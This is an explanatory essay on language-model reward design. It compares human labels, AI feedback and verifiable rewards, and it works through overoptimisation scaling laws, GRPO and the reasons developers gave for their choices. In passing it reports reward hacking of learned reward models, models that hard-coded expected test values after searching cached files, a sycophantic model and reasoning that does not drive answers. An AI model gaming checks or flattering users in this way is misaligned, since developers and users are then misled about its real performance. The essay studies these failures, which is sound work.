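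Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting summaries beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment. When the two were compared directly, the summaries from the combined labels won 48% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, so adding AI labels to the human ones brought no measurable improvement.

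A judge's agreement with people poorly predicted how much people liked the model trained on its labels. Agreement on summaries rose with the judge's size, from 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 to 78.0% for the largest. But people preferred a model trained on the smallest judge's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the largest. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue), but the final models were equally popular.

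Lee and colleagues compare their judge's 78.0% agreement with human labellers to the 73% to 77% at which people agreed with one another in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries. This comparison may favour the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, and those are probably easier. Dubois and colleagues found lower rates on everyday instructions, where GPT-4 matched people's choices 65% of the time and people matched one another 66% of the time.

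The researchers also checked whether experiments with AI labels lead to the same conclusions as experiments with human labels. They trained models by various methods on each kind of label and ranked the methods by the results. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98. AI labels are therefore a good tool for choosing a training method, though the researchers say they did not aim to produce a good model from them.

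### Sending the hard pairs to people

If an AI judge labels most pairs correctly, a developer can keep those labels and pay people to label only the rest. The difficulty is finding the judge's mistakes without having people check every pair.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a way of doing this in *RLTHF* (2025). GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then score the same pairs with the reward model and subtract the score of the response GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it preferred. A large positive gap means the label fits a pattern the reward model has learned from across the data, so the label is probably correct. A gap near or below zero means the label conflicts with the pattern or the pair shows no clear pattern.

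The researchers sort all the pairs by this gap. They automatically reverse the labels at the bottom, because these contradict the pattern most strongly, and send the pairs just above them to people. They train the next reward model on the AI labels that seemed most reliable and on the human corrections, which they include several times so that the many AI labels don't outweigh them. After several rounds, the latest reward model relabels the whole dataset.

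With people labelling 6% of the pairs, accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, 7% was enough to raise it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and measured how often their outputs beat the starting model's:

| Who labelled the pairs | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
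| GPT-4o, with people labelling the 6–7% that looked doubtful | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The summary results match Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels alone were about as good as human ones. The dialogue result contradicts that finding, since a model trained on GPT-4o's labels did no better than the starting model. Xu and colleagues deliberately did not tune the judge's prompt to the data, and they used a different training method, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. In both columns, human labels were much more useful on doubtful pairs than on random ones. It is more surprising that the mixture beat an entirely human set. The researchers attribute this to their filtering, which also removed some of the human labellers' errors.

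These results call for caution because the study used the "human" labels already in the datasets instead of hiring labellers, and had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decide which outputs won. The accuracies also look suspiciously high. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained entirely on human labels predicted people's choices on Anthropic's dialogue data only 72% to 76% of the time. The two teams presumably tested on different selections of pairs, and a developer shouldn't count on 90% accuracy.

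If the method works in practice, a developer will buy far fewer human labels but have more reason to buy good ones. At Lambert's prices, labelling every pair with a model costs at most a cent per pair, and paying a person $1 each to label the doubtful 6% adds an average of six cents. The total is about seven cents per pair, most of which goes to people. If the doubtful pairs need a $10 expert, the total rises to about 61 cents, of which 98% goes to people.

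Doubtful pairs are probably more common in expert fields, where there is less evidence about AI labels. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. Some researchers have used AI judges in these fields anyway, increasingly with a rubric for each task. Liu, Shi and Sun cite work from 2025 in which GPT-4o supplied the reward by judging whether medical answers were correct, but this example doesn't show how its labels compare with doctors' labels. In September 2026, Lambert wrote that researchers still had not fully established in which domains AI labels outperform human ones.

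He also reports that companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage over competitors. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. A company that pays a hundred times more for a human label presumably thinks it gets something a model can't provide.

### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is error that varies from one label to the next, such as a tired labeller's slip, and bias is error that goes in the same direction each time, such as a judge's tendency to overrate bulleted lists.

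Averaging removes the first kind of error but not the second. Suppose a labeller estimates how much better one output is than another, with a constant bias *b* and random error of standard deviation *σ*. The average of *n* independent estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ² / n

Adding labels shrinks the second term but not the first. In a made-up example, people have no bias and a *σ* of 1, while the AI judge has a bias of 0.3 and a *σ* of 0.5. A single human label then has an expected squared error of 1 and a single AI label 0.34, so the AI label is better as well as cheaper. But no number of AI labels can bring the error below 0.09, while 12 human labels, costing $12 at $1 each, bring it to 0.083.

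Few developers would buy 12 labels for one pair, but training a reward model on thousands of different pairs also averages out errors. Different labellers' mistakes tend to cancel out. If an AI judge favours lists in every pair, however, the reward model learns to score lists highly, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce a great many of them.

Consistent with this, a small experiment by Lee and colleagues found that averaging repeated judgments from the same model did not make the labels more accurate. They had the judge reason about each pair of summaries 16 separate times and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed, and 16 samples did no better than 4. They suspect that the added randomness made the reasoning worse.

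The low noise of AI labels was a problem for Dubois and colleagues, who wanted to simulate human labellers. A single GPT-4 judge matched people's choices well on average but was too consistent to imitate a group of people, and experiments with it gave misleading results about overoptimisation. They had to add disagreement by using their pool of 13 judges and reversing 25% of the labels at random.

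A developer can remove a bias it knows about, but biases that nobody has noticed stay in the labels. If the judge prefers outputs in a certain position, showing it each pair in both orders lets each output benefit once. For other biases, the developer can change the judge or the data. Lambert notes that models tend to prefer their own outputs to those of other models, which is a reason not to use a model as the judge when its own outputs are being compared.

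Human labels are biased too. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies consistently enough to produce an evasive assistant, and the evaluators of Reddit summaries favoured longer ones. These errors were systematic, so hiring more people under the same instructions would have reproduced them.

DeepSeek took precautions against both noise and bias when it made the 66,000 preference pairs for R1's helpfulness reward model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers had their earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times and averaged the judgments to reduce noise. They randomized the order of the two responses to counter position bias, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset to counter a preference for long answers. They also kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The reward model was still trained on any other biases in DeepSeek-V3's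 judgments.

At four judgments per pair, the 66,000 pairs needed at least 264,000 judgments, not counting the pairs that DeepSeek discarded. At a cent each, that many AI judgments cost $2,640. The same number of human judgments at $0.67 each would have cost about $177,000, more than half of the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1's computing.

Reward models trained on human labels can also be hacked, so the AI labels may not have caused the reward hacking that limited this reward model to 400 steps.

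## Replacing the reward model with an automatic check

AI feedback replaces the human labeller, but the developer usually still trains a reward model on the labels and must decide how much to trust it. Where an answer key exists, the developer can drop the reward model too. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a short verification function. The function's standard stays the same however far the model being trained drifts.

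An automatic check saves the cost of the labels and of running the reward model, though one set of ordinary labels would have been cheap for a run as long as R1-Zero's. It has a larger effect on how long training can continue before it starts to do harm.

### One training step

At each step of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), grades each attempt against its group of 16. If 4 of the 16 attempts at the divisor question end with 24 in the box, each of the four has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other twelve has −0.58. The update applies to the whole text of an attempt, so it also makes any good steps in a wrong attempt less likely. But if all 16 attempts contain the factorisation 2³ × 3² × 5, the four increases in its likelihood and the twelve smaller decreases roughly cancel. A mistake that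 appears only in wrong attempts, such as multiplying the exponents without first adding 1 to each, becomes less likely because no correct attempt offsets the decreases.

GRPO also slows changes to the model by limiting how much one update can gain from changing an attempt's probability and by subtracting a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying R1-Zero to its starting point. Letting a model drift far from its starting point would be reckless with a reward model that is reliable only near the outputs it learned from.

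If a share *p* of the attempts is correct, a correct attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)):

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success counts for a great deal, but a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds teaches nothing about the question, because no reward differs from the mean. (R1-Zero also earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags, so a group of wrong answers could still teach it formatting.)

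If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains both successes and failures is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That chance is 99% for a question the model solves a quarter of the time, 15% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and under 2% for one it solves once in a thousand. A checker is therefore of little use to a model that almost never succeeds, which may partly explain why verifiable rewards existed for about two years before they became standard. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this training was first tried on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, with no meaningful improvement on competition mathematics, and that large gains appeared only from 32 billion parameters upwards. It attributes the failures to the small models repeating themselves in long answers. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did later improve, so size can't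 be the whole explanation. Cheaper labels would not have prevented these failures.

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which compares each attempt's reward with a prediction from a second network called a value model. They got their best results when they started the value model from a reward model trained on preference labels, so Tülu 3 still made some use of those labels even though a program supplied the reward. GRPO instead compares each attempt with its group's average reward, so it needs no value model, which is typically about as large as the model being trained.

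### Overoptimisation

An automatic checker avoids problems that arise with a learned reward. Measuring these problems with human judges would mean paying people to assess outputs at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) considered that too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a model in place of human judges.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the truth, calling it the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. The study then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, and optimised a language model against a proxy. Because the gold model could score any output at almost no cost, the study could track both the true reward and the proxy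 reward.

The proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward with two curves. One is for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the developer generates *n* outputs and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the optimised model's outputs differ from the original model's. α describes how quickly optimisation improves the outputs at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

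Setting the slope of the reinforcement-learning curve to zero puts the peak at

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd*

and the curve returns to zero at *e* times that distance, about 2.7 times as far out. Take made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The gold reward peaks at 1.5 when *d* is 7.4, and by *d* = 20 the model is no better than when it started, though its proxy score has never looked higher. If a better reward model cuts β by a tenth, the peak rises by a quarter and moves 40% further out.

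Random errors in the proxy would not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves, then each extra point of proxy reward brings a fixed fraction of a point of true reward:

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, so progress never reverses. Because the gold reward did reverse, the proxies must have had errors of a different kind. They may have consistently overrated certain unusual outputs, which training then reinforced.

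The penalty for drift didn't solve the problem either. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward that the model reached at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. Dropping the separate reward model while keeping the labels isn't enough either. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) do this by training the language model directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A checker adds outside information about which outputs are right, which can't be obtained by using the same preference labels in a different way.

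### What more labels buy

A developer can delay the peak by buying more labels. Gao and colleagues found that training a small proxy on more comparisons raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one.

Spending money on labels improves the model. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best gain in true reward that a developer can reach grows as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

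*M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different outputs, so the labels can't help a developer do better than pick the best of those 2*M*. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *n* random draws is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average, a gap that grows extremely slowly with *n*. The same theory implies that the distance a model can safely drift, measured as KL divergence, grows only with log *M*.

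To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgments and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. For their smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

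At $0.67 each, 300,000 human labels would cost about $200,000. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again, to 4.57, would take about 1.2 billion labels and $800 million. On the plain log M curve, the same gain would take 150 million labels and $100 million. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the tested range, so they indicate only how sharply the cost of further gains rises.

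Cheaper labels make little difference to this. If the price fell by 90%, the same $200,000 would buy three million labels, and the extra gain would be about 30% of the gain from increasing the number of labels from 600 to 300,000. On this evidence, a lower price would have made human labels more attractive but still not a good basis for very long training, which favours the scalability explanation over the cost explanation.

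However, the labels in both studies came from models. Aouad and colleagues also selected among outputs instead of training a policy, and collected all their comparisons on a fixed starting model. For Llama 2, Meta labelled the newest model's outputs every week. Such fresh labels may be worth more than the formula implies, although they would still arrive only once a week.

### Results in Tülu 3 and R1

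Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on 29,946 prompts whose outputs a program can check. Of these, 7,473 were school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 7,500 were competition problems from the MATH dataset, all with known answers. The remaining 14,973 were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The reward was 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. They started from models already trained on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), so the gains below are in addition to any from preference training.

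| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

(The tests for the largest model differed slightly from the others.)

Most of these gains are small, and they come on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The largest model's result on MATH is more striking, because preference training had lowered its score from 63.4 to 59.9 and training with automatic checks raised it to 67.3. The smallest model's final run took 65 hours on eight chips, or about $1,000 at the hourly rate of $2 per chip that DeepSeek assumed for its own.

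Lambert and colleagues came closest to comparing the two rewards directly in an experiment on GSM8K. They trained one set of models on the check alone and another on the check plus a reward model's score, varying the drift penalty in each. The check alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the scores made performance noisier, especially the average across all tests. So a developer would have done better to leave out the reward model even if they already had it and could use it for free. That supports the capability explanation, though only for one task. The reward model was probably trained on the AI labels in UltraFeedback, and one trained on careful human labels for mathematics might have hurt performance less.

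DeepSeek reported far larger gains. R1-Zero began as a pretrained model with no assistant training and learned only from automatic checks. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are numbers, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives results for DeepSeek-V3, an assistant the company built from the same pretrained model with more conventional methods.

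| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was much better than V3 at mathematics but much worse at following instructions. The table can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also differed in training length and data. DeepSeek did not run the obvious control, which would be to train for 10,400 steps against a reward model trained on human labels. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that performance in such a run would have peaked well before the end, but nobody appears to have published one at that scale.

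R1's last stage of reinforcement learning comes closest to demonstrating this. In one run, DeepSeek's helpfulness reward kept rising while programming performance fell, which matches the curve that Gao and colleagues described. For R1, DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, which kept the model on the early part of that curve, where optimising for the reward still improves performance.

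A short period of training with a learned reward was evidently still worthwhile for tasks that had no automatic checker. Over the whole stage, R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and its score on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%, while its AIME score barely moved. Some of the gain may reflect training for the test, since DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's own judging prompt to produce its preference pairs.

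### From marking steps to marking answers

When only the final answer is checked, a solution with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth gets the same zero as nonsense, so many researchers expected better results from marking each step. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A model trained on such judgments, called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution.

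Human step labels for mathematics are expensive. Even at 30 cents each, the low end of the prices for ordinary preference labels, 800,000 of them would cost $240,000, and judging a step in a competition problem takes more skill than choosing between two chat replies.

Later that year, a method called Math-Shepherd replaced the human labellers with an automatic check. It takes a partial solution, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the endings reach the known answer. Suppose a solution to the divisor question has got as far as 2³ × 3² × 5. If seven of eight continuations reach 24, that step gets a high score. If the next step multiplies the exponents to get 6, and only one of eight continuations then reaches 24, that step gets a low score. The method requires many more generated solutions. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80.

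DeepSeek tried process rewards and gave them up even though the labels could be produced automatically, which suggests that labelling cost was not the main obstacle. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that steps in general reasoning were hard to define, automatic labels could be unsatisfactory, and manual labels would not scale. A learned process reward model also brought back reward hacking. The developers found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the added computing in large-scale training. Peiyi Wang, first author of *Math-Shepherd*, was one of the two people who created R1-Zero, which received no reward for its intermediate steps.

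In mathematics, researchers first replaced human step labels with automatic ones, which saved labelling costs. They then stopped using step labels, which didn't save labelling costs but removed a learned reward model that training could exploit.

A reward based only on final answers does not require the written reasoning to be sound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a trained model's reasoning points clearly to one answer and whether it influences the model's answer. To test the first property, the paper asks a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning. It finds that rewarding final answers guarantees neither property. This may not matter much to a developer who wants correct answers, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

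### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training raises the 1% to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 percentage points, but pass@256 rises by only about 8.

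Yue and colleagues reported roughly that pattern in 2025. They found that standard RLVR often raised pass@1 but did not expand, and sometimes narrowed, the set of problems the model could solve given many attempts, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). The formula for the advantage suggests two reasons. The model learns nothing from a problem when none of its attempts are correct, and training favours solutions that already work, which can make rare but useful ones disappear.

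DeepSeek's own account is close to this view. The developers say that pretraining had exposed their model to a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. They conclude that realizing this potential depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems to compare a pretrained model of 4 billion parameters with a version they had trained by GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the pretrained model write the solutions, but inserted the GRPO-trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

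The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Substituting the trained model's tokens at later points of disagreement contributed more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. Most of that extra benefit disappeared when the researchers inserted the untrained model's own most probable token at those points instead, so it depended mostly on the trained model's specific tokens.

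Even at 4%, the inserted tokens can have a large effect, because each one changes everything that follows, and the mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the untrained model's. Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the sharpening theory by sampling from the untrained model in a way that strongly favoured solutions it already gave a high probability. This helped a little on the easier MATH problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, so training did more than strengthen the model's existing preferences.

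Their experiment supports the complaint about lost variety. With 256 attempts at each problem, a mixture of the trained and untrained models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. With 16 attempts, however, the trained model still solved more than the untrained one, 40% compared with 30%.

Others reply that RLVR can create new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia argued that much longer training expands what a model can solve, and reported tasks on which the base model failed however many attempts it had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training improves simple skills the model can already practise, and that the model then combines them into solutions that were absent before. This is plausible because the success rates of individual steps multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half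 the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time, so it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach without having learned any new steps.

On that view, the two sides are partly describing the same change at different scales, and whether the result counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the base model gets. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* takes a middle position. It accepts that standard RLVR is stuck when every attempt fails, and proposes a curriculum to help the model past that point. If this is right, questions of suitable difficulty become the scarce input.

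The dispute has limited bearing on why developers changed rewards, because both sides compare the trained model with its base model rather than with a model trained on human labels. Users also tend to ask an assistant a question once rather than 256 times, so a developer would want the rise in pass@1 even if the base model could already produce every correct solution given enough attempts.

### When the check is wrong

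Checkers also make mistakes, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Some reject correct answers. Lambert and colleagues found that models often solved a MATH problem correctly but ignored the requested format. Looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised the measured score by as much as 10 points. They used the same flexible matching for the training reward.

If a checker rejects a share *m* of correct attempts and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong attempt falls from 1 to

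1 − m − f

With *m* at 10% and *f* at 5%, the difference is 0.85. As long as the errors are random, training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly.

A flawed checker does the most harm on hard problems, where a developer most wants the model to improve. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the same checker wrongly accepts 1% of failures, more than nine in ten of the rewards will go to wrong answers. When the only accepted attempt in a group of 16 is wrong, it still gets the full advantage of +3.87. If it passed because of a trick that works repeatedly, such as code that satisfies a weak set of tests without solving the problem, the model learns the trick.

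Having a reference answer seems to matter more than what kind of program checks against it. DeepSeek's developers found that a language model comparing an answer with the reference also resisted reward hacking, at least for answers of a sentence or less. The method did not generalise well to long-form writing, which has no such reference.

A checker that never makes mistakes can still be an incomplete reward. As Lambert and colleagues loosened the penalty for drift, Tülu 3's average score across all tests usually fell, which they call overoptimisation. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released version, but tended to do worse on other tests. R1-Zero, whose reward did not depend on readability, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To reduce this mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a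 test on a smaller model, that reward slightly reduced programming performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read.

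## The reasons developers gave

Developers often cited the cost of human labels as a reason for adopting AI feedback, but they hardly mentioned it when explaining their use of verifiable rewards.

For OpenAI, the clearest account is by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They describe how a language model can check replies against written safety rules, a job that would otherwise need human labels. For Anthropic there is also a later account by Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling reinforcement learning there and discussed verifiable rewards in 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*

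The table classes a reason as cost if a larger budget would have solved the problem the developer describes.

| Source | Change | Reason given | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | AI feedback | To "scale supervision" as AI systems begin to outperform people | Scalability |
| | | To get rid of evasive replies, which human labellers had rewarded | Capability |
| | | To avoid collecting new labels whenever the aim of training changes | Scalability |
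| | | To state the aims of training in a short, readable list | None of the three |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | AI feedback | Good human labels are "expensive", and AI labels "over 10x cheaper" | Cost |
| | | AI labels are faster to collect | Scalability |
| Mu and colleagues, 2024 | AI feedback | Human safety data are "costly and time-consuming" to collect and maintain | Cost and scalability |
| | | Labellers fall back on personal biases when instructions are vague | Capability |
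| Lambert and colleagues, 2024 | AI feedback | GPT-4o had a "cheaper cost per request" than other AI judges | Cost, but of AI labels |
| | Verifiable rewards | "Targeted improvements" in mathematics and instruction-following | Capability |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 | Verifiable rewards | Human reasoning data take a long time to gather and limit scale | Scalability |
| | | Human reasoning introduces bias and caps performance | Capability |
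| | | Learned reward models "may suffer from reward hacking" | Capability and scalability |
| | | Retraining reward models takes computing and complicates the pipeline | Cost, but of computing and engineering |
| Douglas, speaking to Patel, 2025 | Verifiable rewards | People are "quite bad judges of what a better answer is" | Capability |
| | | Paying people to guide a model through each task is very expensive | Cost |

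### Reasons for AI feedback

When Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, it already had preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons, some about helpfulness and some about harmlessness. Bai and colleagues kept the human helpfulness labels and replaced the harmlessness ones. Anthropic had already paid for both, so price can't explain why it replaced only one set. The researchers replaced the harmlessness labels because those labels had taught the assistant to be evasive, and because they wanted to see how far they could get with almost no human input.

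"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" suggests that AI supervision may be more efficient than collecting human feedback, but it presents this efficiency as a way to concentrate human effort on a small amount of high-quality oversight rather than as a way to save money. It also objects that nobody can understand the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, whereas anyone can read a list of principles. A developer might want a readable list even if human labels were free, instant and excellent, so this reason doesn't fit an explanation based on cost, speed or quality.

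OpenAI's complaint is more plainly about money. Mu and colleagues describe labellers ranking replies to people who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Fixing such a mistake often means relabelling the data or collecting more, which the researchers call expensive and slow. A larger budget would pay for the relabelling, but the work would still take time.

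Their alternative breaks a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply. The total reward is then

reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability)

where the weights come from fitting the rules to example replies that another model wrote. To change the policy, researchers rewrite the rules and refit the weights. They labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the prompts.

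Mu and colleagues contrast their method with Sparrow, an earlier rule-based system that used more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. If each annotation cost $10, 14,000 would cost $140,000, which OpenAI could easily have paid. A company that revised its policy every month would pay far more, and would also spend much of its time waiting for labels that matched the current policy.

Developers also had to wait for models that could judge well before they could rely on AI feedback. On the 518 replies, the smallest of OpenAI's four grading models, which would have been the cheapest to use, was right about the statements only 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The largest was right 94% of the time. Before Anthropic adopted AI feedback, Bai and colleagues ran a similar test there on 438 pairs of replies, about half of which they had written to be harder than an earlier set. They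 concluded that large models might soon judge as well as preference models trained on human labels.

Lee and colleagues at Google make the most explicit argument about cost, but they weren't describing their own spending. The human labels in their experiments came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released. When they discuss their results, they mention faster collection first and call the tenfold cost saving "another benefit".

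### Reasons for verifiable rewards

R1's developers also complained about human data, but mostly about reasoning traces, which are worked solutions for a model to imitate. For the question about the divisors of 360, a trace would show the factorisation 2³ × 3² × 5, the addition of 1 to each exponent, and the product 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, reliance on human-written reasoning traces slows scaling and passes human biases on to the model. It also limits performance, because training a model to copy people doesn't reward it for finding better methods. A larger budget could buy more traces, but they would still be no better than the best human solutions.

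The cap does not seem to have been a pressing problem for R1. After training R1-Zero without any human traces, DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of long worked solutions. Some came from R1-Zero, and human annotators tidied them up. DeepSeek reports that these carefully designed examples improved performance over R1-Zero and made the output more readable. Its objection therefore seems to be to depending on human reasoning at scale, and it kept using human annotation where it had no reliable reward.

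The complaint about retraining reward models concerns computing and engineering, and has little to do with labels. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 132,000 outputs. If training on each one took as much computing as one of R1-Zero's attempts, a rough calculation puts the cost of retraining at around $5,000, compared with about $44,000 for new human labels. DeepSeek complained only about the smaller expense, perhaps because it had another model label its pairs and so never had to pay for human labels. Even if human labels were free, DeepSeek would still have had the computing cost and the extra work of interrupting a long run to replace its reward model.

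(An appendix to the paper does refer in passing to a lower "annotation burden". That is as close as the developers come to citing the price of labels.)

Lambert and colleagues justify verifiable rewards in Tülu 3 without mentioning the cost of labels. They present the method as a simplification of earlier work that improves particular skills while preserving the others. They did consider expense when choosing an algorithm for preference training, and picked DPO over PPO partly because a DPO run took about four hours on one machine and a PPO run took 28 hours on two, or 14 times as much machine time. They still used PPO for the verifiable rewards, even though it was more expensive.

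Douglas's main reason is the quality of the training signal. He told Patel that human feedback made outputs more like what people wanted but didn't necessarily make models better at difficult problems, because people have biases such as a preference for length. He considers a correct answer or a passed unit test a much cleaner signal, though not a perfect one. Models have searched cached files for what a test checks and then written the expected values into their code.

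Douglas also discusses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of chatbot users, which cost developers almost nothing. He says that a thumbs-up can be "a pretty terrible reward signal" and gives the example of an OpenAI model that became sycophantic. Developers had a huge supply of these free judgments and still looked for something else. But the clicks are much less careful than the labels developers buy, so they don't show what would happen if good labels were free.

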